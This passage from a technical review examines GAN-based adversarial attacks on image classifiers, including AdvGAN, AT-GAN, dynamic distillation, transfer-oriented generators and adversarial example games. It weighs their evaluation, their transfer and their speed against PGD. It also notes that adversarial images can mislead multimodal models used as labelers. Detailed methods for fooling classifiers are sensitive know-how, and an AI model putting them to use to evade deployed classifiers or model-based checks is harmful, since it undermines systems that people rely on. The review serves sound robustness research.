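AT-GAN's success rates are therefore upper limits. If people accepted the intended label for 80% of the images that fooled the iteratively trained model A, the success rate would fall from 91.4% to 73%, still far above PGD's 5.9%. The lead over latent search is much smaller and would disappear if AT-GAN's images kept their intended label only 93% as often as images from latent search.

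### Automatic measures

Human studies cost money, so many papers use automatic scores instead. FID compares two sets of images, so it doesn't measure whether each image shows what was requested. Suppose a conditional generator draws flawless digits but always one higher than requested, so a request for a 3 yields a 4 and a request for a 9 yields a 0. Its images have the same distribution as real digits, so its FID is as good as it can be. A classifier that labels every image correctly will never output the requested digit, so an automatic count will record a 100% attack success rate even though the classifier made no mistakes.

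LPIPS compares an image with an original, so it can't score an image generated from noise. For a perturbed image, a low LPIPS score can suggest that the image has stayed close to its source, which makes a change of label less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An auxiliary classifier does at least provide a check on the class, but two networks trained on the same data may well share some mistakes. Song and colleagues used theirs for house numbers and faces but not for MNIST digits. They didn't test any dataset both with and without the extra term, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped.

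Fazlija and colleagues tested how well automatic scores agree with people's judgments. Their six attacks change a photograph's colours or alter it with a diffusion model. None uses a GAN, but the scores are of the same kind. The 346 participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, and no attack came within 0.2 points of the real photographs' average, the margin for counting as equivalent. The Fréchet distance in the table is FID with a newer feature network, and the kernel distance is a related measure; lower is better for both. The image counts follow from each attack's success rate on 2,966 photographs.

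| Attack | Average human rating | Successful images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 240 | 1865 | 0.049 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 420 | 1329 | 0.041 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 910 | 548 | 0.074 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 |

The Fréchet distance (FID) ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. Fazlija and colleagues rightly take this as a warning against such metrics, but the image counts probably explain much of the reversal. FID tends to be too high when estimated from few images, and AdvPP had less than a tenth as many as NCF. The kernel distance is less affected by this problem, and it puts people's two favourites first but gets the rest of the order wrong. FID comparisons between attacks should at least use equal numbers of images, which is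 easy to forget when the attacks succeed at different rates.

Scores for single images did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 measures that compare an image with its original. The most consistent, TOPIQ, rarely reached a correlation of 0.3 with the human ratings.

They also had GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, rate the same pictures. This would cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with £215 for a human study. GPT-4o flagged 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It was therefore least reliable on the most convincing images, where a researcher would need it most. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models' ratings may be closer to people's.

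Better models might also label images, but the same kind of attack can fool them. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial images using public CLIP models, which match pictures to text, and found that the images also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They didn't test GAN-made images, and a digit designed to fool a small MNIST network may well not fool these models. Still, a labeling model that shares some of f's mistakes would reject valid examples, and an attacker who trained against the labeling model could get invalid ones accepted. Comparing the model's labels with human labels on a sample of images is a cheap way to check for these errors.

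### Are realistic examples just ordinary errors?

Suppose an image passes both tests, so that it looks real, keeps its label and still fools f. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that such an image is simply a generalisation error, the kind of mistake that any test set measures. Their argument relies on the low-dimensional surface, or manifold, that real images probably occupy. An adversarial example on the manifold is one that f gets wrong although its intended class y is still the most probable one under the true data distribution:

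$$f(\tilde{x}) \ne y, \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \ne y.$$

The image has a non-zero probability under that distribution, so it could have appeared in the test set and counted as an error. Better generalisation should therefore remove that error.

To test this, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known manifold from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of shape. They first attacked the pixels with PGD and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each result. That point was almost always the original image, so ordinary perturbations leave the manifold nearly at right angles. Then they searched the manifold for adversarial examples by changing the parameters that generate a letter while keeping its class and font fixed.

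They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one both ways. As the training set grew, test error and the success of the attack on the manifold both fell, while the success of the pixel attack barely changed. Results were similar on handwritten characters from EMNIST, where a separate VAE-GAN (a GAN combined with an autoencoder) for each class replaced the known manifold. Training on the manifold examples also improved accuracy on clean images, most of all when there was little training data.

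This is good evidence for the fonts, where the construction guarantees the label. The evidence gets weaker as the manifold gets harder to model. On Fashion-MNIST, test error and attack success were less closely linked, and training on the examples hardly helped. Stutz and colleagues say that most of their CelebA examples were not very realistic. They rely on a separate model for each class to keep the label, and did not ask people to confirm it.

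The main objection is that a GAN's outputs do not match the data manifold. Song and colleagues attribute their attack's success to covariate shift, in which f receives inputs from a different distribution than its training data. If so, low test error does not protect f, and more data of the same kind may not help. The evidence supports this explanation for their digits, since people could often tell them from real ones in paired tests, and training on them lowered clean accuracy. Training on Poursaeed and colleagues' images raised clean accuracy, which fits Stutz and colleagues' account better.

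Poursaeed and colleagues' results suggest that the adversarial images are unusual errors. After retraining, their LSUN classifier got 78.4% of these images right, up from none, while its error on clean images fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%. If the adversarial images had been a fair sample of its ordinary mistakes, fixing 78% of them would have cut the clean error to about 2.4%. Many of them probably lay just past that one network's decision boundary, where the search had stopped, and another network might have classified them correctly without adversarial training. They may be generalisation errors in Stutz and colleagues' sense, but they come from a part of the distribution that test sets rarely sample, though a search reaches it within ten steps.

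## Can a generator fool a classifier it was not trained on?

An attacker who lacks the weights of the target classifier f can still train a perturbation generator on a substitute, $\hat f$. The attacker can query f and train $\hat f$ to match its outputs, or use a known classifier as $\hat f$ and rely on transfer without querying f. Both methods often work against ordinary classifiers but do far worse against classifiers with strong adversarial training.

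### Imitating the hidden classifier

Hu and Tan used a GAN in 2017 to disguise malware from a hidden detector, in a system known as MalGAN. Xiao and colleagues applied a similar idea to images, using distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. In the static version, the attacker collects images that f did not train on, records f's outputs for them, and solves

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(\hat f(x),\, f(x)\big),$$

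where H is cross-entropy. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against $\hat f$ with its usual loss.

This objective only makes the two classifiers agree on clean images, but G is trained to produce images that $\hat f$ misclassifies. Suppose G smears a handwritten 3 so that $\hat f$ gives probabilities of 0.2 to 3, 0.7 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, while f gives 0.9 to 3 and 0.05 to each of the others. G's loss rewards this image even though f still classifies it correctly. Static distillation doesn't correct $\hat f$, because it never compares the two classifiers on the smeared image.

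Dynamic distillation adds that comparison. Each round has two steps:

1. With $\hat f$ fixed, train G and D against it.
2. With G fixed, query f on the perturbed images and update $\hat f$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(\hat f(x+G(x)),\, f(x+G(x))\big).$$

For the smeared 3, the second term is 1.58, and it would fall to 0.39 if $\hat f$ matched f exactly. Once $\hat f$ learns to classify the image as a 3, the smear no longer fools it, and training pushes G toward a different change. Over many rounds, the changes that remain tend to fool f too.

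The table gives the attack success rates, with the rates for a generator trained on f itself in the last column.

| Target classifier | Static | Dynamic | Trained on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

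The substitute had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why static distillation already worked well against that model. With dynamic distillation, sharing an architecture made little difference on MNIST.

G never receives a gradient from f, so its examples have to transfer from $\hat f$ to f. Xiao and colleagues' claim that this attack does not depend on transfer is therefore only partly true. Dynamic distillation makes the transfer easier by fitting $\hat f$ to f on the examples G generates.

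Dynamic distillation, which also won a public black-box challenge on MNIST, has to query f many times. One pass over 10,000 training images takes 10,000 new queries, and Xiao and colleagues don't report their total. Once trained, the generator can perturb more images without further queries, whereas a query-based search needs new queries for each image. The objective also uses f's full outputs, so $\hat f$ would have much less to learn from if a service returned only its top label.

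The attack was much weaker when the target classifier f had a defence that the attacker didn't know about. Xiao and colleagues made examples by imitating an ordinary model B, then tested them on three adversarially trained versions of B, where they succeeded between 10.3% and 12.2% of the time.

### Training on a known classifier

Without querying the target classifier, the attacker can't correct the ways the substitute differs from it. Later generators are therefore trained to change something that many classifiers have in common, not just the substitute's final prediction.

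*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) changes the loss. It calls the substitute a "discriminator", but this is a frozen classifier that plays no part in judging realism, and a fixed pixel limit keeps the images close to the originals. Write a for the substitute's raw scores on the clean image and a′ for its scores on the perturbed one. An ordinary untargeted attack maximises H(a′, y). The relativistic loss is

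$$H(a' - a,\ y),$$

where H first turns the differences into probabilities. It is large when the true class has lost more ground than the other classes.

The paper attributes the method's success to a contrastive signal that does not depend on the kind of image, and says that the loss also keeps the substitute confident on clean images. The second claim can't be right, since neither the frozen substitute nor the clean image changes when G does. The clean scores only alter the size and direction of the gradient. Suppose the clean scores are 9 for the true class and 1 and 2 for two others, and G has not yet changed anything. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has a size of only about 0.001, because the classifier is so confident. With the relativistic loss, the differences between the clean and adversarial scores are all zero, so each class gets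 a probability of one third and the gradient has a size of 0.67. The paper also notes that the relativistic loss gives larger gradients, which seems a simpler explanation for the gain. The logarithm in the loss of Poursaeed and colleagues solves much the same problem.

With a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four unseen ImageNet classifiers by 7 to 9 points, for example from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16. The targeted version of the loss probably doesn't help, because the cross-entropy term it adds for the clean image doesn't depend on G and so has no gradient with respect to G.

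The paper's headline figure of about 99% also needs some care, because it measures transfer between two closely related ImageNet classifiers. The generators were trained on paintings or comics to attack VGG-16 and then tested on VGG-19, so only the training images came from another domain. Transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 was much weaker, at 47.9% for the generator trained on paintings and 58.2% for the one trained on comics, both below the 63.4% reached by an older universal perturbation.

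In a harder test, the substitute was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, so the attacker had no ImageNet classifier. The table compares random noise with a generator trained on comics. The perturbation limits are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Pixel limit | Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Generator | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| 10 | Noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
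| 16 | Generator | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| 16 | Noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 32 | Generator | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | Noise | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |

The generator clearly learned something that carries over from X-rays to photographs. But the 88% at a limit of 32 is less impressive because plain noise changes 61% of the same classifier's answers.

Training the generator for longer made its perturbations transfer better to ordinary classifiers and worse to adversarially trained ones. Blurring the perturbations had the opposite effect. With a perturbation limit of 16 and Inception-v3 as the substitute, a slight blur raised the success rate on three adversarially trained networks from 65–75% to 76–85% and slightly lowered it on ordinary networks. An attacker therefore has to guess which kind of classifier the target is. The three adversarially trained networks had only ensemble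 adversarial training, which trains a classifier partly on examples made for other networks and is weaker than training on PGD examples.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, known as LTP, ignores the substitute's answer altogether. Its generator maximises the distance between the features of the clean and perturbed images at one of the middle layers. In outline, this is

$$\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \big\| h(x') - h(x) \big\|,$$

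where h(x) is that layer's output and x′ is the perturbed image after clipping. The reasoning is that networks with different architectures, training data and even tasks learn similar features in their middle layers, such as textures and simple shapes, and only combine them differently later on. A perturbation that scrambles those features should then upset any network that relies on them. It also needs no labels.

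*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that target other properties that models share. FAP focuses on the frequency components of an image that matter most and depend least on the particular model. DSVA uses features from two vision transformers trained without labels, DINO for the image's overall structure and MAE for its local texture. Its generator's loss uses the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and perturbed images.

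### A common test

Researchers usually test these methods with different substitutes, pixel limits and images, but Wang, Ge and colleagues ran seven generator attacks in one benchmark, using 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and a pixel limit of 16. Xiaosen Wang, who led this work, also led AT-GAN. The default substitute is ResNet-50, and the other classifiers are three convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The published averages include ResNet-50, which inflates the results of any attack trained on it, so the table lists it separately.

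| Attack | ResNet-50 | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| Cross-domain attack | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| ADA | 71.7% | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% |
| FAP | 87.0% | 59.4% | 26.9% | 36.8% |

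GE-AdvGAN, which builds on AdvGAN, edits the gradients that train the generator, using copies of the image altered in the frequency domain. ADA is designed to shift the classifier's attention and produce varied perturbations. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

The two oldest methods, LTP and the cross-domain attack, score highest in the benchmark, and neither has a discriminator that judges realism. Their lead on convolutional networks is nearly complete. LTP's advantage over the cross-domain attack is mostly on transformers, which fits the idea that middle-layer features are widely shared. However, the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of other differences between the two methods. Transfer still depends on architecture. LTP fooled Visformer, which mixes convolutions with attention, on 98.4% of images, but ViT, a pure transformer, on only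 53.5%.

The comparison may not be entirely fair. GE-AdvGAN and ADA fooled ResNet-50 less often than they fooled VGG-16, which would be odd if they had trained on ResNet-50. DSVA's low figure is easier to explain, because its features come from transformers.

The average over the defences is harder to interpret because it mixes defences that failed with ones that worked. HGD, which removes noise from the image before classifying it, failed on 94.8% of the cross-domain attack's images and 97.3% of LTP's. On an adversarially trained classifier, the same attacks scored 42.1% and 41.1%, only one or two points above the 39.7% scored by repeated FGSM, the weakest attack in the benchmark. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, so most of these successes are probably photographs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

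Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, because an ordinary mistake rarely lands on the chosen class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator so that the substitute's outputs on perturbed images have the same distribution as its outputs on real images of the target class. The training also matches how images relate to their neighbours, and it needs 1,300 images of each target. In the benchmark, this method, TTP, hit the target class on 52.3% of images for the three other convolutional networks and 24.7% for the transformers. M3D, which trains the generator against two classifiers at once and reduces the disagreement between them, reached 76.0% and 51.3%. Both methods reached only 0.2% on the adversarially trained classifier.

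### Playing against every classifier of a kind

M3D's second classifier makes it harder for the generator to exploit the quirks of the first. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, take this much further by training the generator against the hardest opponent in a whole class of classifiers, $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker knows that f belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ and has data similar to f's training data, but can't query f. The game is

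$$\max_G \min_{\hat f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f(G(x,y,z)),\, y)\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad d(G(x,y,z),\, x) \le \varepsilon.$$

G receives an image, its true label and some noise, and outputs a perturbed image within the limit. The substitute learns to give that image its correct label. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, it isn't trained to tell real data from generated data.

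The substitute $\hat f$ keeps adapting to the generator, as in dynamic distillation, but it is trained on the true labels and doesn't need f's outputs. If G learns perturbations that fool only the current $\hat f$, the next few updates train $\hat f$ to resist them.

Let V be the value of the game, and G* a generator that achieves it. For every classifier f in the class,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(G^*(x,y,z)),\, y)\big] \ge V,$$

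because V is the loss of the classifier that copes best with G*. This is a guarantee of transfer, which the other methods lack. Bose and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the order of the max and the min makes no difference. The game then has an equilibrium, and V is also the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ can achieve. So if the class contains one very robust classifier, V is small and the guarantee promises little.

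Linear classifiers show what such an attack looks like. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a score of $w^\top x$ and a limit of ε per pixel, the best generator is

$$G^*(x,y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}(w^*),$$

where w* is the most robust set of weights, provided none of them is zero. Every example of a class moves by the same amount in the same direction, which brings the averages of the two classes closer together. Linear classifiers depend heavily on those averages, so the shift hurts all of them.

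There are two gaps between the theorem and a real attack. First, the theorem requires $\mathcal{F}$ to be convex, meaning that a blend of any two classifiers' outputs must also be the output of some classifier in the class. Linear classifiers with fixed features satisfy this, but neural networks with a fixed architecture do not. Bose and colleagues argue that networks come close, and leave open whether training would reach the equilibrium. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both the attacker and the classifier randomise, and proves that approximate equilibria then always exist. However, its algorithms are for building a robust mixture of classifiers, not for attacking one.

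The second gap is that V bounds the loss, not the number of errors. With ten classes, a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.109 and each of the others 0.099 has a loss of 2.2 and makes no mistakes. A classifier that always gives every class 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, so if $\mathcal{F}$ includes it, V can't exceed 2.3. A classifier can therefore meet the theorem's bound while making almost no mistakes. But ordinary classifiers are usually confident, so in practice a high loss tends to mean wrong answers.

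Bose and colleagues found that the attack works best with an added term that keeps $\hat f$ accurate on clean data. This makes sense, since a real target has usually learned to classify clean images and not to resist G. The term, with weight λ, changes the guarantee to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(G^*(x,y,z)),\, y)\big] \ge V_\lambda - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big],$$

where $V_\lambda$ is the value of the new game. The better f is on clean images, the less the last term takes away.

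The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for targets with a different architecture from the substitute, with a pixel limit of about 8/255. The second figure in each cell is for DI-Attack, a gradient-based attack that randomly transforms the input. It was the best of the alternatives in every case.

| Substitute | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
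| ResNet-18 | 93.8 / 77.4% | – | 80.2 / 74.0% | 93.1 / 87.1% | 88.4 / 85.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.7 / 61.1% | 97.3 / 69.1% | 81.8 / 61.9% | – | 92.7 / 71.6% |
| VGG-16 | – | 96.1 / 64.5% | 85.2 / 58.8% | 94.1 / 64.1% | 89.5 / 60.9% |

The targets' error rates on clean images were between 7% and 13%, so the attack caused nearly all of the errors. The game's results also depend much less on the choice of substitute. But the rival attacks use a fixed classifier and no generator, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the game. When the attacker knew the architecture but not the exact training data, the game led by less on CIFAR-10 (87.0% against 84.0%) and tied on MNIST at 89.5%.

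Under attack, classifiers defended with ensemble adversarial training had error rates of 50% to 87% on MNIST and 41% to 52% on CIFAR-10. The public networks of Mądry and colleagues, which were trained on PGD examples, resisted the attack much better. Their error rates rose from 0.8% to 5.9% on MNIST and from 12.9% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10. Bose and colleagues left larger datasets such as ImageNet for future work.

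### Do complete inputs transfer?

If a fully synthesised example shows a different digit from the one intended, every good classifier will give it a different label from the intended one. Such errors can therefore inflate transfer rates as well as attack success rates.

Song and colleagues avoided this by removing the images that people did not assign to the intended class. They had made the images to fool Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, and they tested the remaining ones on five other classifiers. These are the error rates, with and without the optional noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

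| Classifier | Clean images | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Certified, Kolter and Wong | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

Song and colleagues call this moderate transfer. Without noise, the transfer rates in the first three rows look weak for an attacker hoping to reuse an image. All of the images fooled the original target, but a network with the same architecture and ordinary training classified 95% of them correctly, so the images mostly exploit weaknesses of one set of weights. Adding noise raises the rates in four of the five rows, but a change of 0.3 per pixel is large for MNIST. Without a test of random noise, it is hard to tell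 how much of the increase comes from the attack.

For AT-GAN, Wang and colleagues generated adversarial examples against MNIST model A and tested them on four versions of model C. They did not have people check the labels.

| Training of model C | AT-GAN | Latent search | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.3% | 23.8% | 97.5% |
| Adversarial | 24.6% | 20.8% | 6.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 27.9% | 20.6% | 4.1% |
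| Iterative adversarial | 17.2% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The latent search scores almost the same on all four, as we would expect if wrong labels caused the errors. In Song and colleagues' attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues, people rejected 14.8% of the images, and about 6% of the valid ones fooled an adversarially trained ResNet. If that ResNet had also disagreed with the intended label on every rejected image, the success rate without human checking would have been about 20%. The two experiments used different networks, so the match with the latent search's score may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the search's apparent transfer comes from images of the wrong digit.

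At least 48 points of AT-GAN's 65.3% are likely to be real transfer to an ordinary classifier rather than the result of wrong labels. Assuming that all four versions of the classifier received the same images, the iteratively trained one agreed with the intended label on 82.8% of them, so most of the images probably showed the right digit. The 17.2% on the iteratively trained version is much less certain to be transfer, since it could consist largely of badly drawn digits.

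The results differ on the celebrity faces. AT-GAN again fooled the ordinary network more often (63.7% of images) than the adversarially trained ones (15% to 18%), but the latent search did the opposite, fooling the ordinary network on only 9.6% of images and the adversarially trained ones on 21.5% to 38.8%. Wrong labels should affect all four networks about equally, so this difference must have another cause, perhaps that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that the search happens to change.

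## How do GAN attacks compare with gradient-based attacks?

Once trained, a perturbation generator is faster than an attack that solves a new optimisation problem for every image. Under the same size limit, though, its perturbations can't be stronger on average than the best possible perturbation for each image. PGD often fails to find that best perturbation, so a generator can still outperform it in practice.

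### The cost of sharing one generator

Let ℓ be the classifier's loss on the true label, and let G be any generator whose perturbations all stay within ε. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\ \ell\big(f(x+G(x)),\,y\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The maximum on the right is taken over a set of perturbations that includes G(x), so the inequality holds for each image and therefore on average. The two sides are equal only if G finds a best perturbation for almost every image. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two sides are success rates and the inequality still holds. This argument does not apply to AT-GAN or latent search, because they do not limit how much the pixels can change.

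The *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) calls a model like G "fully amortized" because after training it predicts solutions without access to the objective. An experiment in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives an idea of how much this weakens attacks. Wang and Yu attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with generators that received different inputs, under a pixel limit of 8/256. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

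| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked classifier |
|---|---|
| None | 91.6% |
| Generator that receives only random noise | 45.3% |
| Narrow generator that receives the image | 31.1% |
| Generator that receives only the true label | 11.2% |
| Wide generator that receives the image | 6.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1.3% |

The label-only generator amounts to ten fixed patterns, one for each class, yet it beats the narrow generator that receives the whole image. The narrow generator must map each image to a suitable pattern, and it probably lacks the capacity to do so. The wide generator comes within five points of PGD. It also transferred better than PGD to a second copy of the classifier, which is consistent with the inequality because the inequality applies only to the classifier under attack.

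PGD has the same upper limit as a generator. Mądry and colleagues describe FGSM and PGD as attempts to solve the inner maximisation, and either can fall short of the maximum. PGD starts again on each image and takes a limited number of steps. If the gradient is close to zero, or leads to a poor local maximum, the attack on that image fails. A generator's weights combine gradients from thousands of images, so it can apply a pattern that worked on other 3s to a 3 whose gradient is useless. In theory, either the generator or PGD could therefore be the stronger attack.

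Whether a generator beats PGD can depend on how many steps PGD takes. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) trains a generator alongside the classifier, giving it each image and the classifier's gradient at that image. On CIFAR-10, the generator cut the classifier's accuracy to 49.7%, compared with 51.2% for PGD with 20 steps and 47.7% for PGD with 100. The generator's result is more impressive because the classifier had trained specifically to resist it.

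This generator is semi-amortised because it still needs a gradient from f for every image. Other researchers have gone further in that direction by training a network to choose each step of an iterative attack. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020), such a network reached higher losses than the hand-designed attacks throughout the first 10 steps, and with 40 steps it was about as strong as PGD with 100 steps.

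### Speed

Two papers compare how long attacks take to generate 1,000 adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues report less than 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues report 0.2 seconds for AT-GAN, 0.3 seconds for FGSM, 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' latent search.

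The generator is the fastest attack in both the AdvGAN and AT-GAN papers. Comparing AdvGAN's time with AT-GAN's would mean little, though, because FGSM takes five times as long in the AT-GAN paper as in the AdvGAN paper, so the hardware or code must differ.

These times exclude training time, which neither paper reports. AT-GAN is 1.6 seconds faster than PGD per 1,000 examples. If training took an hour, AT-GAN would have to generate 2.25 million examples (3,600 / 1.6 = 2,250 batches of 1,000) to make up that time. The break-even number is very different for the other attacks.

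| Generator | Attack it replaces | Time saved per 1,000 examples | Examples needed to recover one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Carlini–Wagner | over 3 hours | under 340 |
| AT-GAN | Latent search | about 150 seconds or more | 24,000 or fewer |
| AT-GAN | PGD | 1.6 seconds | 2.25 million |
| AT-GAN | FGSM | 0.1 seconds | 36 million |
| AdvGAN | FGSM | 0.05 to 0.06 seconds | 60 to 72 million |

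For all ten target classes, AdvGAN needs ten generators, which multiplies the figures in its rows by ten.

MNIST classifiers are small, so their gradients take little compute. Generators compare better on larger classifiers, where gradients take longer to compute. PAR-AdvGAN's published speed against Inception-v3 is about 60 times PGD's. At that speed, a generator would save enough time to offset an hour of training after about 20,000 images.

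For a one-off test on MNIST, the generator's speed has little value. At 1.8 seconds per 1,000 images, PGD takes 18 seconds to attack all 10,000 test digits. Even 50 restarts would take only about 15 minutes, a quarter of the assumed training time. Speed matters more when millions of examples are needed, mainly for adversarial training. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images require five million adversarial examples.

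### The MNIST challenge

The best direct comparison of attack strength comes from a public contest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network to resist PGD and published its code and architecture, but kept its weights secret. Contestants submitted altered versions of the 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on them. Its accuracy on the unaltered digits was 98.5%.

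AdvGAN led the black-box table when submissions closed in October 2017, reducing the network's accuracy to 92.76%. Florian Tramèr came second at 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. AdvGAN won narrowly under equal conditions, by 78 digits out of 10,000.

The organisers then released the secret weights and opened a white-box table, which doesn't include AdvGAN. Xiao and colleagues' white-box results come from a different copy of the network, which had been public from the start. The two copies have the same architecture and training method but different weights.

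| Attack | Accuracy of the public copy | Accuracy of the formerly secret copy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| PGD, without the 50 restarts | 93.66% | 92.52% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.69% | – |
| PGD with 50 random restarts | – | 89.62% |
| AdvGAN | 88.93% | – |
| Guided Local Attack (2021), the best entry | – | 88.00% |

AdvGAN is well ahead of PGD in the first column. But 50 restarts lowered PGD's figure by 2.9 points in the second column, which suggests that Xiao and colleagues compared AdvGAN with a weak version of PGD. AdvGAN's 88.93% and the 89.62% for PGD with restarts are too close to rank, because the 0.7-point gap is smaller than the differences between the two copies under FGSM and ordinary PGD.

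As a rough estimate, if restarts helped as much on the public copy, PGD would cut its accuracy to about 90.8%, still higher than under AdvGAN. The best entry on the leaderboard lowers accuracy 4.5 points further than ordinary PGD, and the same difference on the public copy would give about 89.1%, almost the same as under AdvGAN. So AdvGAN's result was probably strong for its time, but nobody has shown that it beats a well-run search for each image.

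Gradients may be a poor guide for attacking this network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the same network with two improved versions of PGD, and both left its accuracy at 90.6%. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.6%. A generator that averages gradients over many images may avoid this problem, which would help explain why AdvGAN did so well here.

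### AdvGAN against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues also report that AdvGAN does better than FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack against networks with adversarial training. They tested five architectures, each with three versions of the defence, and AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was MNIST model B with iterative training, where FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. Success rates were low for all the attacks, with AdvGAN's ranging from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10.

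Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, so they made every example against the original, undefended network and then tested it on the defended one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure white-box robustness. They state this openly, but their label for the setting, "semi-whitebox", is easy to misread, because the attacker has the weights of the undefended network and not those of the defended network in the table.

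Wang and colleagues' AT-GAN paper includes white-box PGD attacks on defended networks with the same architectures as models A and B.

| Model and defence | AdvGAN, made for the undefended network | PGD, made for the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| A, FGSM training | 8.0% | 92.6% |
| A, ensemble training | 6.3% | 85.1% |
| A, iterative training | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| B, FGSM training | 7.2% | 42.4% |
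| B, ensemble training | 5.8% | 98.2% |
| B, iterative training | 6.6% | 36.2% |

All six defences look about equally good in the AdvGAN column, but three of them fail at least 85% of the time in the PGD column. This is partly due to gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that researchers once thought training on FGSM examples gave white-box robustness, but later found that it relied on gradient masking.

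On CIFAR-10, the test makes iterative training look like the weakest of the three defences, although it is the strongest against white-box attacks. All three attacks succeed most often against it. With the smaller ResNet, AdvGAN succeeds 29.5% of the time against iterative training and 16.0% against FGSM training. Iterative training lowers accuracy on clean images, so many of these successes are probably photographs that the network would misclassify without an attack.

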